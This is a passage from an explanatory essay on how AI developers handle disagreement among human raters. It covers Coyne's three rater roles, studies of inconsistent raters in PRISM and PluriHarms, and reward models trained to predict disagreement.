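Adapting a shared version can save a lot of work. If only 150 of the 3,000 strings need different wording in Mexico, five volunteers cast 90 votes each instead of 1,800, but someone first has to find those 150 strings. *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* lists sharing translations between Spain and Latin America among Facebook's unsolved problems. Facebook had tried simple machine translation for this, but the results weren't good enough. Current language models would probably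 do much better.

The groups don't have to follow national borders either. In Mozilla's *[es-419] [Fx] New localization*, volunteers proposed a common version for Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela, because they wanted one version for each variety of Spanish.

### Three roles a rater can have

How a developer should treat disagreement also depends on why the developer asked for judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may stand in for the designers, judging as the designers would if they had the time. They may give evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer states the right dose of a medicine. Or they may have authority as members of the public, so their choice counts because of who they are, even if nobody can show that it is correct.

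Designers can freely overrule raters who stand in for them. OpenAI treated InstructGPT's raters as stand-ins and wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. If raters provide evidence about a fact, designers need a good reason to disregard that evidence. If raters have authority, designers have agreed to let them settle the matter, at least within limits.

Applied to the usual quality controls, these distinctions lead to different rules for each role:

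| Control | Standing in for the designer | Evidence about a fact | Authority as a member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who judge as the designer does | People who know the subject | A random or representative group |
| Gold items | The designer's own answers | Independently checked answers | Only to test whether people read the task |
| Removing outliers | Suitable if they differ from the designer | Suitable if they are often wrong | May silence people who are entitled to a say |
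| Agreement statistics | Useful | Useful | Not a measure of quality |
| Majority vote | Usually sufficient | Usually sufficient | Needs a reason why the minority should accept it |

Coyne advises against using any gold items for raters with authority. But an item that only checks whether the rater has read the text, such as an answer that repeats the prompt, seems harmless because it doesn't test their values.

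Even on factual questions, developers should check outliers against verified answers before removing them, because the best rater may be the one who disagrees with the rest, as Marta did in the earlier example.

Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, for instance whether people find a word in a popular song offensive. Coyne recommends recording the percentage of raters who do. If 20 of 100 representative raters find the word offensive and the developer removes them as outliers, the estimate drops from 20% to zero.

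Majority rule is a common way to settle questions that people have the authority to decide. Coyne notes that it is easier to accept when the same people vote on many issues and have other chances to win. But if 70% of raters always prefer one style and 30% always prefer another, the smaller group is a permanent minority and will lose every vote.

Few of today's raters have this kind of authority. According to Coyne, a single rater has none, and a group can have it only if the group is random or representative and the developer has consented to the arrangement. Crowd workers and lawyers hired by the hour usually meet neither condition. A company is still responsible for its model if it selected raters who agreed with its staff and then says the public shaped the result.

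Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on different qualities of an answer. Designers could decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and knowledgeable raters could check medical doses. A representative group could decide whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. This would cost more than a single set of ratings, and someone would still have to decide what to do when the qualities conflict.

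### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater without a stable opinion is of little use in any of these roles. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such raters in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

Some PRISM participants scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average difference was 35. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

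The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real opinion and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Of the other five cases, four suggested confusion about the task and one suggested a real but unsettled view. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so these figures don't show how often raters lack an opinion.

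PluriHarms compared each rater's harm scores for prompts with similar meanings. In three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the score differences exceeded 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse, but 7.9% of the responses rated it less harmful by more than 15 points.

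A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. In one pair about finding weaknesses in software, one prompt asks for "detailed steps" while the other specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses. A rater could reasonably consider the first more harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a rater's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the rater's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

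The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's summary describes them as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. An appendix puts the number of changed labels at 17 and reports that 11 changed when the researchers kept only the inconsistent raters. Some labels therefore change simply because different people vote.

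The inconsistency score can also count careful reading as inconsistency. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a dangerous one gets a higher score because the ratings vary, while a rater who considers every privacy prompt very harmful gets a lower score because the ratings are all high. This may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

People may also contradict themselves because a question is hard and they weigh the same considerations differently on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this often happens. They think someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. But they argue that some people have no preference, and that others respond to wording that shouldn't matter. They also doubt that inattention explains all the contradictions, since PluriHarms excluded people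 who failed its attention checks.

The reply is convincing for the greeting and fairly convincing for the reactor prompts. It supports the 18.6% figure less well, because the inconsistency score doesn't distinguish a rater without opinions from one who struggles with hard questions. Removing the inconsistent half also makes the standard of harm stricter, so it changes whose values count as well as the quality of the data. The researchers leave open whether removing that half would produce a better reward model.

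A cheaper first step is to let raters answer "unsure" and to repeat a few items. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater to estimate that rater's consistency reliably.

### Training on disagreement

Developers can keep disagreement in the training data by using every rating instead of the majority vote. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They had 1,095 people from the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters per answer. Training on all the ratings reduced a model's toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes.

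Averaging the ratings achieved 0.229, most of the improvement, so the main problem may have been the majority vote. With three raters and a five-point scale, many answers probably had no clear majority, and a majority vote ignores how strongly the others disagreed. Lower toxicity also doesn't prove that the model better represented its raters' different views.

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and the model trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than the one trained on men's. For emotional awareness, the model trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than the one trained on conservatives' ratings.

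Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 among women and the same among men, so a model for either group still has to average over people who disagree. Each participant rated just five answers, too few to learn much about individual tastes. As with the versions of Spanish, dividing people into smaller groups might capture more differences but would leave less data for each model.

A reward model can also be trained to predict how widely opinions will vary. One of Zhang and colleagues' models gives each answer an average reward and a spread. If two rewards differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie. If they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, it predicts a slight preference, and above that a strong one.

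Suppose two answers have the same average reward. If the difference in reward between them varies across raters with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 79% of raters will call them a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will, and 45% will strongly prefer one answer or the other. An ordinary reward model gives both answers the same reward in either case, so it can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

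Zhang and colleagues tested how often each model chose the answer that raters preferred, and how well it detected contested comparisons. The detection score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen high-agreement one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Preferred answer, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Preferred answer, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
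|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| One reward, every rater's label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Adding a spread improved detection without making the model worse at choosing the preferred answer. Training an ordinary reward model on every rater's label did not help, because its output was still a single number. Even the best detection score is modest, since the model would put about a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

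A single average and spread also describe a divided group poorly. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, a bell curve centred on 3 predicts many scores that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated human ratings often form such clusters, and that a more flexible model fits them better than one that predicts a single score.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variation in ratings, but its models often underestimated disagreement on the most polarising items. It suggests assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide people, much as a controversy index could direct reviewers to disputed translations. Because the models miss some of these items, developers should also collect extra ratings on a random sample.

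Researchers can study patterns in how raters disagree only if developers publish each person's ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2 first contained only average scores and later added the individual ones. But the dataset still doesn't identify the raters, so nobody can use it to find out whether the same people disagree in the same way across many answers.

Evaluation can also penalise a model for respecting disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge named a winner in 76% of MultiPref's most contested comparisons, slightly more often than in comparisons where people agreed. They also examined 50 divisive prompts from WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge. In six cases, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost in five of them.

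When raters disagree, it would often be sensible to let users choose. Facebook's users could choose between Spanish versions, and a chatbot can let each user choose between a short and a long answer. But the developer can't leave the choice to the user when the answer could harm someone else, such as when raters disagree about whether a chatbot should help with a dangerous request.
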